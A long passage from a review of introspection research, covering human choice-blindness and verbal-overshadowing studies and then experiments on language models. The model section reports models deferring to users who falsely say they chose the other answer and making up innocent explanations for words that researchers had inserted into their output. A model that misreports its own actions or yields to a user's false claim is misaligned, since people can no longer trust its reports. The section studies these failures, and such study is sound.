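It is less clear how they caused it. People look longer at a face they have to explain, and extra viewing alone can make a face more appealing. In a second experiment, 20 people went through the card trick and another 20 looked for ten seconds at a face they had chosen or openly rejected. The rate of repeating the original choice fell from 83% to 62% with the trick and from 88% to 78% with extra viewing, though chance could explain the second drop. With so few people, the two drops are not reliably different, so viewing may account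 for part of the effect, although Johansson and colleagues conclude that it can't be the mechanism.

They also argue that people who had secretly noticed the swap would have to guess the purpose of the experiment and change their later answers to please the researchers. Grassi and colleagues favour the simpler possibility that a person may notice the wrong face, decide it is just as attractive and change their mind. Several of their participants described a choice as a toss-up between similar pictures and later correctly marked that pair as swapped. Someone who has just praised a face aloud may also want to stay consistent. Later choices therefore show that swaps can change preferences, but not that people failed to notice the swaps.

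Johansson and colleagues explain the change by self-perception, the theory that people infer what they like from what they seem to have done. They preferred this to cognitive dissonance mainly because the early pupil recordings showed no sign of discomfort after unreported swaps. The 2023 recordings make that reason much weaker.

### Explanations that look alike

The other main reply concerns participants' explanations, since one would expect people to hesitate, hedge or say less if they knew they were explaining the wrong choice. The 2005 ratings of emotion, detail and certainty showed no difference between explanations for swapped and unswapped choices. Johansson and his colleagues then collected 480 new explanations from 80 people, asking for a short answer in about half the cases and encouraging people to talk for a full minute in the rest. After leaving out detected swaps and unusable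 recordings, they analysed 391 explanations, of which 163 were for unreported swaps.

They counted pauses, laughter, hedges such as "I think", and many other features of the language. Two of about 50 comparisons were statistically significant. In the long answers, people explaining a real choice used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives. Chance would produce two or three such results from that many tests, and neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations.

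The group also compared the explanations using software that represents a word's meaning by the words that tend to appear near it in a million words of Swedish text. They found no difference in meaning between explanations of swapped and real choices. The software did distinguish men's explanations from women's, so it could detect at least some differences.

This is reasonable evidence that people who let a swap pass don't usually sound uneasy, which counts somewhat against covert detection. Like the 2005 ratings, it is much weaker evidence of where the explanations come from, because someone who chose a face for its eyes and someone who is making up a reason on the spot will both talk about eyes. Johansson mentions that untrained listeners do little better than chance at spotting lies from the words alone, and that specialised software is right only 60 to 65% of the time, but this doesn't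 imply that most true statements are lies.

### The three claims

In the supermarket example, the influence claim was that the music changed what Clara bought. Experimenters who study choice blindness make no such claim about the original choice. They know which face a person preferred but not why, so they can't say whether the person understood the real reason. They can show that the swap changed later choices, and that it changed the explanation whenever someone cited a feature that only the wrong face had.

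Participants fail to notice some of the swaps they don't report, but not all of them. In the photograph experiment, which had eight swaps per person and used no conjuring, many silent participants probably noticed. Grassi and colleagues expect covert detection in the card experiments too, but they didn't test for it there. A card trick also makes a third outcome more likely, in which a person feels that something is off and concludes that they misremembered. That is reasonable, because photographs don't normally change while someone is holding them. At the sixth swap, one Tübingen participant said they had sometimes wondered earlier whether the mistake was their own.

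Eight of the ten people who never mentioned the swapped photographs said that they had given reasons for choosing them. Grassi and colleagues call this confabulating, but the term fits only people who wrongly decided that they must have chosen the picture, and so believed the reasons they gave. People who knew they hadn't chosen it were not sincerely mistaken. They were more like Swati, the shopper who heard "why did you choose this?" as a request for a good justification.

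On the construction claim, if the man with the earrings was sincere, he didn't get his reason from a memory of choosing that face. He may have looked at the photograph and named something he really does like, rather than relying on general beliefs about what men find attractive. Comparing participants with outside observers would help distinguish these two explanations. If outsiders who see the same photograph guess "earrings" as often as participants say it, the reason could come from shared beliefs. If participants' reasons match their own tastes better than the outsiders' guesses do, they are drawing on something more personal.

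### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

Some readers of this research conclude that people also make up their reasons for ordinary choices. The argument has some appeal because someone who hasn't noticed a swap has nothing prompting them to start inventing reasons, and presumably explains the choice as they normally would.

But the same method can give a false answer in one case and a true one in another. If someone secretly sets a clock an hour fast, the next person to read it will confidently give the wrong time. This doesn't show that people make up the time when the clock is right. Similarly, a man may explain a choice by looking at the photo in his hand and saying what he likes about the face. If it is the face he chose, the feature he names may well be the one that attracted him, in which case his explanation would be true even though he constructed it.

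The swap also rules out a correct answer, because any true reason for choosing the first face is a poor explanation for choosing the second, unless both faces have the same feature. Louise Antony made a similar objection to the stockings experiment, that it tested people's reasons in a situation where they had no good ones to give. Memory of the original choice evidently shapes some explanations too. In the pension study, most explanations for unreported swaps still described the fund the person had originally picked.

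The swap experiments can't show how often people explain ordinary choices with reasons built from the picture they are shown rather than recalled from the choice. Johansson points out that there is no way to sort explanations of ordinary choices as his team sorted those that followed a swap. When the option shown is also the option chosen, both kinds of reason will mention the same features.

To separate them, a researcher needs independent evidence of what mattered to the person. The 2025 experiments on imaginary homes offer a way to get it, by estimating each person's attribute weights from 100 choices. A researcher could add a few swaps to that task and ask for reasons after the swaps and after some ordinary choices. Suppose a man has consistently chosen homes for their size, and on some ordinary trials the home he picks is larger and also has a better kitchen. If he says "size", he has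 named what drove his choices, even though other visible features would have sounded just as good. If, across such trials, he cites the kitchen about as often as the size, he is probably just naming the home's visible advantages, as he would have to do after a swap he hadn't noticed.

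## Verbal overshadowing: does putting an experience into words distort it?

The experiments so far mostly test whether people know what influenced them. Another worry is that people know their own minds well enough until they try to describe them. In 1890 William James compared introspecting on a fleeting thought to trying to turn up a gas lamp quickly enough to see how the darkness looks. The best-known experimental evidence that describing an experience can distort it comes from research on eyewitnesses.

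### The bank robber

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half the participants spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the other half listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from a line-up of eight photographs. Of those who had listed capitals, 64% chose the right man, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

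Verbal overshadowing is the finding that people recognise something they have seen, such as a face, less well after describing it in words. In another experiment in the same paper, participants described the robber straight after the video and then waited ten minutes before the line-up. Correct identifications fell from 71% to 49%.

Over the following decade, Jonathan Schooler developed a more general idea that connected the finding to the argument about introspection. People only occasionally put their experiences into words. When they do, the words can leave something out, and people may later rely on the words instead of the experience. Suppose Clara drinks her French red, enjoys it and writes "plummy" in a notebook. A month later she remembers the word better than the taste, and buys a plummy wine that she dislikes. She described the taste sincerely while it was in her mouth, so she didn't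 confabulate when she wrote the note, but she later relied on the description instead of the taste.

Verbal overshadowing would extend doubts about self-report to sensations, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people knew with near certainty. It could also affect thinking aloud, the method Ericsson and Simon preferred. In 1993 Schooler and two colleagues reported that people who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems, which are puzzles whose answer tends to come suddenly.

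### Thirty-one laboratories and a mistake

Later studies of faces found smaller effects. Data from a 2001 meta-analysis showed an average drop of about 12 percentage points. In 2012, Gregory Francis argued that the published studies had too many statistically significant results for their small samples. The journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* therefore chose verbal overshadowing for its first registered replication report, by Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014).

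Schooler supplied the original video and line-up and checked the protocol. Thirty-one laboratories joined, and the protocol required each to test at least 50 students per group, or at least 3,100 in all. The control group listed countries and capitals instead of US states and capitals, since students outside the United States might not know the states.

Neither Schooler nor the editors noticed that the protocol had two tasks in the wrong order. They had meant to repeat the experiment in which people waited 20 minutes, described the robber and went straight to the line-up. Instead, students described him immediately after the video and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword. Researchers at participating laboratories spotted the error before data collection finished. The editors and Schooler kept the first round, which resembled the 1990 experiment with the ten-minute wait, and added a second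 in the intended order. They did so before anyone had analysed the results, so the results can't have influenced the decision. Twenty-two of the laboratories ran the second round, with at least 30 students per group and at least 1,320 in all.

| When students described the robber | Correct without describing | Correct after describing | Drop in points (95% confidence interval) | Drop in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
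| First round: straight after the video | 55% | 51% | 4.0 (0.9 to 7.2) | 22 |
| Second round: 20 minutes later, just before the line-up | 54% | 38% | 16.3 (12.1 to 20.5) | 25 |

### A smaller effect that depends on timing

The second round clearly replicated the original effect in direction and statistical significance. All 22 laboratories found a drop, and their results varied no more than expected by chance. The effect was about two thirds of its original size.

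The first round is easier to misread, because counting successful replications would make it look like a complete failure. None of the 31 laboratories found a significant difference on its own, and in ten of them the students who had described the robber did better. But if the true drop is 4 points, about ten laboratories with samples of this size should get a result in the wrong direction by chance. A single study would need about 2,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small, compared with about 150 for a drop of 16 points.

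Rolf Zwaan, who ran one of the laboratories, admitted in a 2014 blog post that he had expected the replication to fail. He thought his own team had not found the effect, but the drop it measured, about 5 points, was almost exactly the average. Pooling the laboratories' results revealed an effect that each laboratory had been too small to detect on its own, whereas pooling in the priming projects left almost no effect.

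Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, took the results as proof that verbal overshadowing is real and can be substantial under the right conditions. He thought its sensitivity to timing might explain why others had struggled to reproduce it. He also wrote that the original 25-point drop lay within the second round's confidence interval, but that interval stops at 20.5.

Small samples are enough to explain why the effect shrank. The 1990 experiment with the ten-minute wait was so small that its confidence interval ran from about 1 to 44 points. Schooler accepted that small samples could be the explanation, but he couldn't "shake the sense that something else may be going on", and compared the shrinkage he had seen in several of his own research topics to beginner's luck.

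Reversing the tasks changed both the wait before describing the robber and the wait between the description and the line-up. The timing matters for police work because witnesses rarely describe a criminal within seconds of the crime, and they rarely see a line-up straight after giving a description.

In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues used online experiments with 4,501 and 3,174 American adults to find out when the effect begins. Describing the robber made almost no difference after 5 or 10 minutes. The drop was 3 points after 11 minutes, 5 after 12.5, 8 after 14, 7 after 15 and 6 after 20. Protzko and colleagues infer that memory becomes vulnerable at around 12 to 14 minutes, but the data are too imprecise to support that range. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the gap between the results at 10 and 15 minutes could be chance.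 The drop was much the same whether people saw the line-up immediately after the description (at 14 minutes) or five minutes later (at 15), which suggests that the wait before describing matters more, though this comparison is just as imprecise.

### Worse memory or greater caution?

In both the original experiments and the replication, the robber was in every line-up. Mickes and Wixted (2015), in *On the applied implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, objected that this makes the result impossible to interpret. A witness picks someone only if a face seems familiar enough. Describing the robber could reduce correct identifications either by making his face harder to tell apart from the others or by making the witness demand more familiarity before picking anyone.

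To tell whether describing a culprit makes witnesses more cautious or makes their memory worse, an experimenter also has to show some people a line-up without the culprit. More cautious witnesses will pick fewer innocent people from it, but witnesses with worse memory will not. Mickes and Wixted point to a 2004 experiment by Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky that included such line-ups. Describing the culprit reduced correct identifications from 80% to 63%, but it also reduced the estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect from 13% to 8%. If half of all line-ups contain the culprit, the chance that an identified suspect is guilty would rise from 86% to 89%, so a court would be wrong to give less weight to witnesses who had described the culprit.

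Clare and Lewandowsky suggested that people become cautious because describing a face makes them realise how hard the task is. If so, putting the memory into words gives people a more realistic idea of how little they remember, without distorting the memory itself.

The 2014 data give mixed evidence about whether describing the robber made students more cautious. Students who described him and then failed to identify him were more likely than the other group to say that he wasn't there rather than pick the wrong man, which suggests caution. But Mickes and Wixted calculated that in the second round, both groups picked a wrong face at about the same overall rate. If students had only become more cautious, that rate should have fallen too. According to Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, earlier experiments with culprit-absent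 line-ups had also produced conflicting results.

Brent Wilson, Travis Seale-Carlisle and Laura Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, repeated the 1990 procedure with the missing line-ups added, and also tested "showups", in which the witness sees only one photograph. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) then repeated the delayed version with 2,000 people and a new video of a middle-aged man stealing a handbag from a parked car. Reviewers approved the plan for the 2022 study before data collection began.

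| Experiment | Culprit picked: control, described | Innocent suspect picked: control, described | Significantly worse at telling them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent Wilson and colleagues, line-up, immediate description | 49%, 52% | 11%, 9% | No |
| Brent Wilson and colleagues, line-up, delayed description | 62%, 38% | 9%, 7% | Yes |
| Brent Wilson and colleagues, showup, immediate description | 65%, 57% | 29%, 18% | No |
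| Brent Wilson and colleagues, showup, delayed description | 68%, 43% | 25%, 17% | Yes |
| Holdstock and colleagues, aged 18–30, delayed description | 60%, 44% | 6%, 3% | No |
| Holdstock and colleagues, aged 60 and over, delayed description | 37%, 20% | 6%, 4% | No |

In all six comparisons, people picked fewer innocent suspects after giving a description, so greater caution is probably part of the effect. It is less certain whether memory also gets worse. Brent Wilson and colleagues found that it did in both of their delayed experiments. Holdstock and colleagues found slightly worse discrimination in both age groups, but the differences were well within what chance could produce, and they concluded that describing the thief had only made people more cautious. Their result weakens the case for damaged memory but doesn't rule out a modest loss.

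If memory does suffer, it may be because people rely on a poor description. Brent Wilson and colleagues found that people who described the robber immediately used more words that distinguished him from the other men in the line-up than people who waited 20 minutes. Both groups used about as many words that fitted everyone. The researchers then gave the descriptions to 128 students who hadn't seen the video and asked them to find the robber. With the immediate descriptions 14% succeeded, and with the delayed ones 3%. This is weak evidence, because the difference was about nine people against two, and random guessing would have been right about 13% of the time. But the explanation fits Clara's notebook, since a witness who has written "young, white, dark hair" may search for those features and overlook what they would otherwise have recognised.

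Describing a face can also help people recognise it later. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, review experiments in which people saw a series of faces and described some of them as soon as each disappeared. They later recognised the faces they had described better than those after which they had counted backwards. Putting something into words may therefore strengthen the memory if people do it while the memory is fresh.

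### Explaining why you like a jam

A related claim, closer to the subject of the 1977 paper, is that people choose worse after analysing their reasons. Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote that paper, tested this with Schooler in 1991. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, about half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

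The jam ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts' ratings, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who had. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people asked for reasons think of features that are plausible and easy to name, such as texture, and then adjust their opinion to fit. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing courses were less likely to choose the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

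A person may simply prefer the 32nd-ranked jam, so disagreeing with experts isn't obviously a mistake. But the experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so there is no reason to expect that one group started with more unusual tastes. If the result is sound, analysing reasons moved people away from what they would otherwise have liked. Wilson, Schooler and others partly answered the objection in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

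The jam experiment had only about 25 people per group, so it probably exaggerates any real effect. There seems to be no registered replication report or other large, close replication. Other researchers have reported conceptual replications. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans predicted the results of games less accurately after analysing their reasons. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating quantities. This suggests that analysis harms some judgements and helps others, but the evidence comes from small, unregistered studies, a kind that has often failed to replicate.

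In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a related but bolder claim, that people make better complicated choices if a distraction keeps them from thinking about the options. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a 2015 replication with 399 people. This is a reason to want a large replication of the jam study before relying on its result. It doesn't refute the jam study, which compared analysing reasons with making an ordinary judgement, not with being distracted.

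Even if the jam result is real, it doesn't show that the reasons people give are false. Suppose a student prefers the smoothest jam until someone asks why. Texture is the easiest thing to talk about, and he decides that good jam should have lumps of fruit. He then rates the lumpiest one highest and says he likes the lumps. That reason accurately explains his new rating, though not his original preference, because being asked for a reason changed which jam he preferred.

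### From faces to reasons

The replicated effect concerns recognising a stranger's face. The experimenters tested whether people could pick out a photograph of the face, not whether their descriptions were true, and they didn't ask anyone why they had done something. Applying the result to introspection requires assuming that describing a feeling or a motive works like describing a face.

Verbal overshadowing is more plausible for some inner states than for others. In 1996 Joseph Melcher and Schooler reported that describing a wine made it harder to recognise later for regular drinkers without formal training, but not for novices or trained experts. They thought the problem arose when people could perceive more than they could say. If so, we should be wary of detailed descriptions of a taste, a tune or a vague unease. The wine experiment would need a large replication of its own before we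 could rely on it much.

Many reasons, such as choosing a flat for its size, are easy to put into words, and very little is lost in doing so. In the 2025 experiments, people who chose between homes reported fairly accurately what had mattered to them. Nothing in the bank-robbery experiments suggests that putting their reasons into words made these reports less accurate.

Preferences between faces are hard to explain, which affects how we read the choice blindness experiments. In the card trick, people had to say why they found one stranger more attractive than another, which is about as awkward as describing the robber. A remark such as "just a nice shape of the face" may reflect a lack of words as much as a lack of self-knowledge. Pension funds are easier to describe, which may be one reason explanations in the pension study so often fitted the original choice.

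## The human experiments repeated on language models

Some of these experiments are easy to repeat on language models, because a model can choose between two options and then explain its choice. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly and then ask it what changed, a test that is possible only with a model.

### Telling a model it chose the other answer

Wu, whose human participants reported only 9% of swapped AI answers, also ran the experiment on fifteen models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large and Qwen3-235B. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better answer in each pair and said why. Wu then calmly told the model it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. As a control, he used the same wording but named the answer the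 model had actually picked.

Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer unhelpful and repetitive, and picked the other. When Wu falsely told it that it had preferred the first answer, it praised that answer as focused and clear, and criticised the one it had picked.

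Despite the resemblance, the model is in a very different position from a person explaining the wrong photograph. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. People in the card trick had only their memory of a face. To give them what the model had, the experimenter would have to leave both photographs face up on the table, next to a signed note saying which one they chose and why. Objecting to a swap would then mainly require reading the note. The near-perfect scores of nine models are therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, and the errors of the other six can't be failures of memory in the human sense.

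Wu also ran a version in which the models answered the first question with only a letter, so they had less to reread. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. It rose from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1, and the abstract's statement that blindness surges to over 50% is based on this one model. Six models still rejected the false statement almost every time, and one accepted it less often than before.

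Wu concludes that some models had been checking the user's statement against their written reasons rather than monitoring themselves. That is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, but it could still reread the letter of the answer it had chosen. It may have trusted the user over its own record, or judged the pair again and found either answer acceptable. Models did accept more false statements when their preference was classed as weak. However, Wu classed a preference as weak whenever it differed from the original human annotator's, and a model can firmly disagree with an annotator.

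In another condition, Wu correctly told each model which answer it had picked, but said that the other was much better and that it should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. (He left out two models because a coding error had added the false statement to their version.) A model that accepts the suggestion has changed its answer, but it hasn't misreported its earlier choice. Still, the result shows how readily these models defer to a user, and deference could also explain some of their acceptances of the calm false statement. Studies of people have the same problem, because some participants notice a swap but politely say nothing.

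### When the record is missing

Experiments on models would be more comparable to those on human memory if the model couldn't reread its earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) set up this condition in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a study of why models change their minds. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half they replaced that answer with "xx".

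The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with that answer or was blank. Much of the model's consistency evidently came from having its first answer in the text.

Sometimes a model asked about an earlier choice never made one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines asking a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". A few turns later, the user asks for the number. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token until that question, every run reaches the question in exactly the same internal state. If the model then picks tokens partly at random, it may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. It can't have settled on either number earlier, because the runs were identical until it answered.

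A person who secretly picks 7 can usually remember it. If the model says it chose 7 because the number felt lucky, it is explaining a choice it didn't make until it answered. Shkolnikov argues that a later report is not enough to show that a model held hidden information, though models may sometimes do so. In Wu's experiment the model had written down its choice, so this problem applies only to reasons that a model gives afterwards.

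### Changing a model's words as it writes

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, came closer to the secrecy of the card trick by altering models' answers as the models wrote them. He tested 19 downloadable models from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Whenever a model wrote "the", his program replaced it with another word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials with simple factual questions.

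Three of the tested models also judged all the replies by majority vote. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their replies, depending on the model, but said that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of replies overall. Most replies became repetitive or incoherent. In some, the models gave innocent explanations. After "scarf" had appeared throughout its answer, Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

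These are false accounts of the model's own actions, much like the man's remark about the earrings. But the test made the right answer unusually hard to give. Nobody told the models that tampering was possible, and a typo is a sensible guess about a strange word in one's own writing. The program also kept replacing "the" in any sentence the model wrote about the problem, which garbled one model's attempt to explain which word was wrong.

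Cetoli found that all 19 models had more trouble predicting the next few words after a swap, and infers that every model registered the tampering internally. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an out-of-place word such as "canoe" would make any text harder to continue, whoever had put it there.

Lindsey tested more directly how a model tells its own words from someone else's. He showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. He then repeated the test, but added the internal activity associated with "bread" while the models processed the original sentence. The models more often said they had meant to say "bread", and they made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

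Neither adding a different word's activity nor adding the "bread" activity after the forced answer had the same effect. The model therefore seems to check a forced word partly against its own earlier activity, which a reader of the conversation can't see. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. The false reason is better evidence of confabulation than most human cases, because the experimenter knows that the word was forced and what changed the model's account of it.

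### Preferences learned only from choices

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) adapted the research on attribute weights, in which people chose between homes and then reported how much each feature had influenced their choice. The team included Adam Morris, who led the human study, and used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat and Thor buying a refrigerator. Each kind of product had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated its weights from those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so both models had largely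 learned the preferences.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they weighed each attribute. These conversations didn't include a model's actual choices, so it couldn't work out the answer from them.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
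| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is a control for common sense. Suppose the researchers trained a model to make Macbeth prefer low ceilings, but the training only partly worked. The model might keep some of the usual preference for high ceilings, which would affect both its choices and its reports. The two would then agree to some extent even if the model had no information about its own choices. In that case, the original, untrained model should also guess the trained model's weights fairly well, since it has the same common sense, but it did hardly better than chance.

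For the third row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Their reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never specified, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because the same general beliefs about Valjean could guide both the choice and the report.

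The trained models clearly did better than the untrained model, which resembles Nisbett and Wilson's outside observer. But the trained models had seen 50 of Macbeth's choices, while the untrained model had seen none. A fairer comparison would use a second model that reads those 50 choices and guesses the weights. The human study made a similar comparison, in which observers watched all 100 choices and the choosers still did better.

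The results also don't show how the models produced their reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose in a certain way may also have given it a tendency to describe that choice correctly, without introspection. It may have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings much as it learned that Macbeth is Scottish. The trained models' correlations are close to the human figure of 0.80 for homes, but people and models may have reached their answers in different ways.

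### Repeating the weights experiment from the inside

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended and actual preference weights. Only the largest began to report the learned preferences accurately, and the reports of two medium-sized models tended to run opposite to their choices. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the 31-billion-parameter model gave accurate reports and a much smaller one did not.

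Early in one training run of the largest Qwen3 model, its choices already matched the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After more training on choices alone, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Evidently, a model can learn to act on a preference before it can describe it accurately.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues found that the models that reported their preferences accurately stored them in earlier layers. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers in a medium-sized model, its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

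They then compared the internal components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting, using 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of components and 0 means unrelated patterns, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The accurate reports seem to draw partly on the same source as the choices, which makes it less likely that the models learned a separate description of how they choose.

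A shared source could mean that the model is reporting on how it decides, or that one stored preference shapes both the decision and the report. The human study left the same question open. Plunkett worked on both AI studies, so a fully independent replication would also be useful.

### Planting a concept

To plant a concept in a model, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that roughly stands for bread. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

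A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected thought before using the concept's word, and then named the concept. Without the requirement about order, the model could have inferred the concept from what it had already written. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

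Lindsey ran these tests on nine Claude models, all released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure comes from models that are now more than a year old. The two most capable models did best, but among the others, performance didn't closely follow capability.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often detected an injection, and neither reported one when there was none, though this was checked in only 30 trials for one model and 50 for the other. The models named the right concept much less often.

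When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3 whether a different model had received an injected thought, it answered yes at many layers just as often as it did about itself. They therefore relied on layers where it answered yes more often about itself. Even at one of those layers, an injection led it to report feeling that it had hands 29% of the time, and to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected injections into itself more often than that, so something beyond a readiness to say yes seems to be involved, but the raw detection rate overstates its ability to detect them.

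### Training and wording change the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ability to notice injections depends on how developers train it after it has learned to predict text. Before this later training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. Afterwards, it detected 10.8% of injections at a fairly weak setting and raised no false alarms. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the pattern of activity linked to refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%.

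The study traced detection to two groups of components. One group produces "no" by default, and the other suppresses the first group in response to unusual activity. Naming the concept depends mostly on other components in later layers. Lindsey co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of the original.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so the model could detect it only from traces left in its stored activity. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a text explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

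The same explanation lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, where guessing would give 50%, so it doesn't seem to simply bring out a hidden ability. Qwen was most accurate, at 84%, when a vaguer question followed meaningless filler text. A single hit rate for a model therefore means little without the exact wording, as with detection rates in choice blindness experiments.

The results for small models conflict. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias fully explained its apparent detections. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Across more than 78,000 measurements, none of the models could detect whether anything had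 changed. Their pooled score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

However, a simple statistical classifier that read the models' internal activity detected the alterations with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another. Ferrara also tested a model trained to report such changes, and it classified all 200 test trials correctly. The untrained models therefore fail somewhere between the internal activity and the answer.

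Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, got better results from three models of similar size. They marked ten words in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked where the injection was. All three models did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. These results don't necessarily contradict Ferrara's, because Zou's team chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately, while Ferrara tried many kinds of alteration. A model also can't pick the right word out of ten just by tending to say yes.

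| Team | Model | Noticed | Named or located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 in 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
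| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | | 66% | 12% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | | 44% | 37% |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | | 54% | 11% |

### Sensing a state, or only that something is odd

When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models could partly identify the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was.

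When the injection of a concept stopped before Qwen3 began its answer, the model detected about as many injections as when it continued, but mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones could take more than 40. The model may name the right concept because the continuing injection pushes it towards that word, without having identified the concept beforehand.

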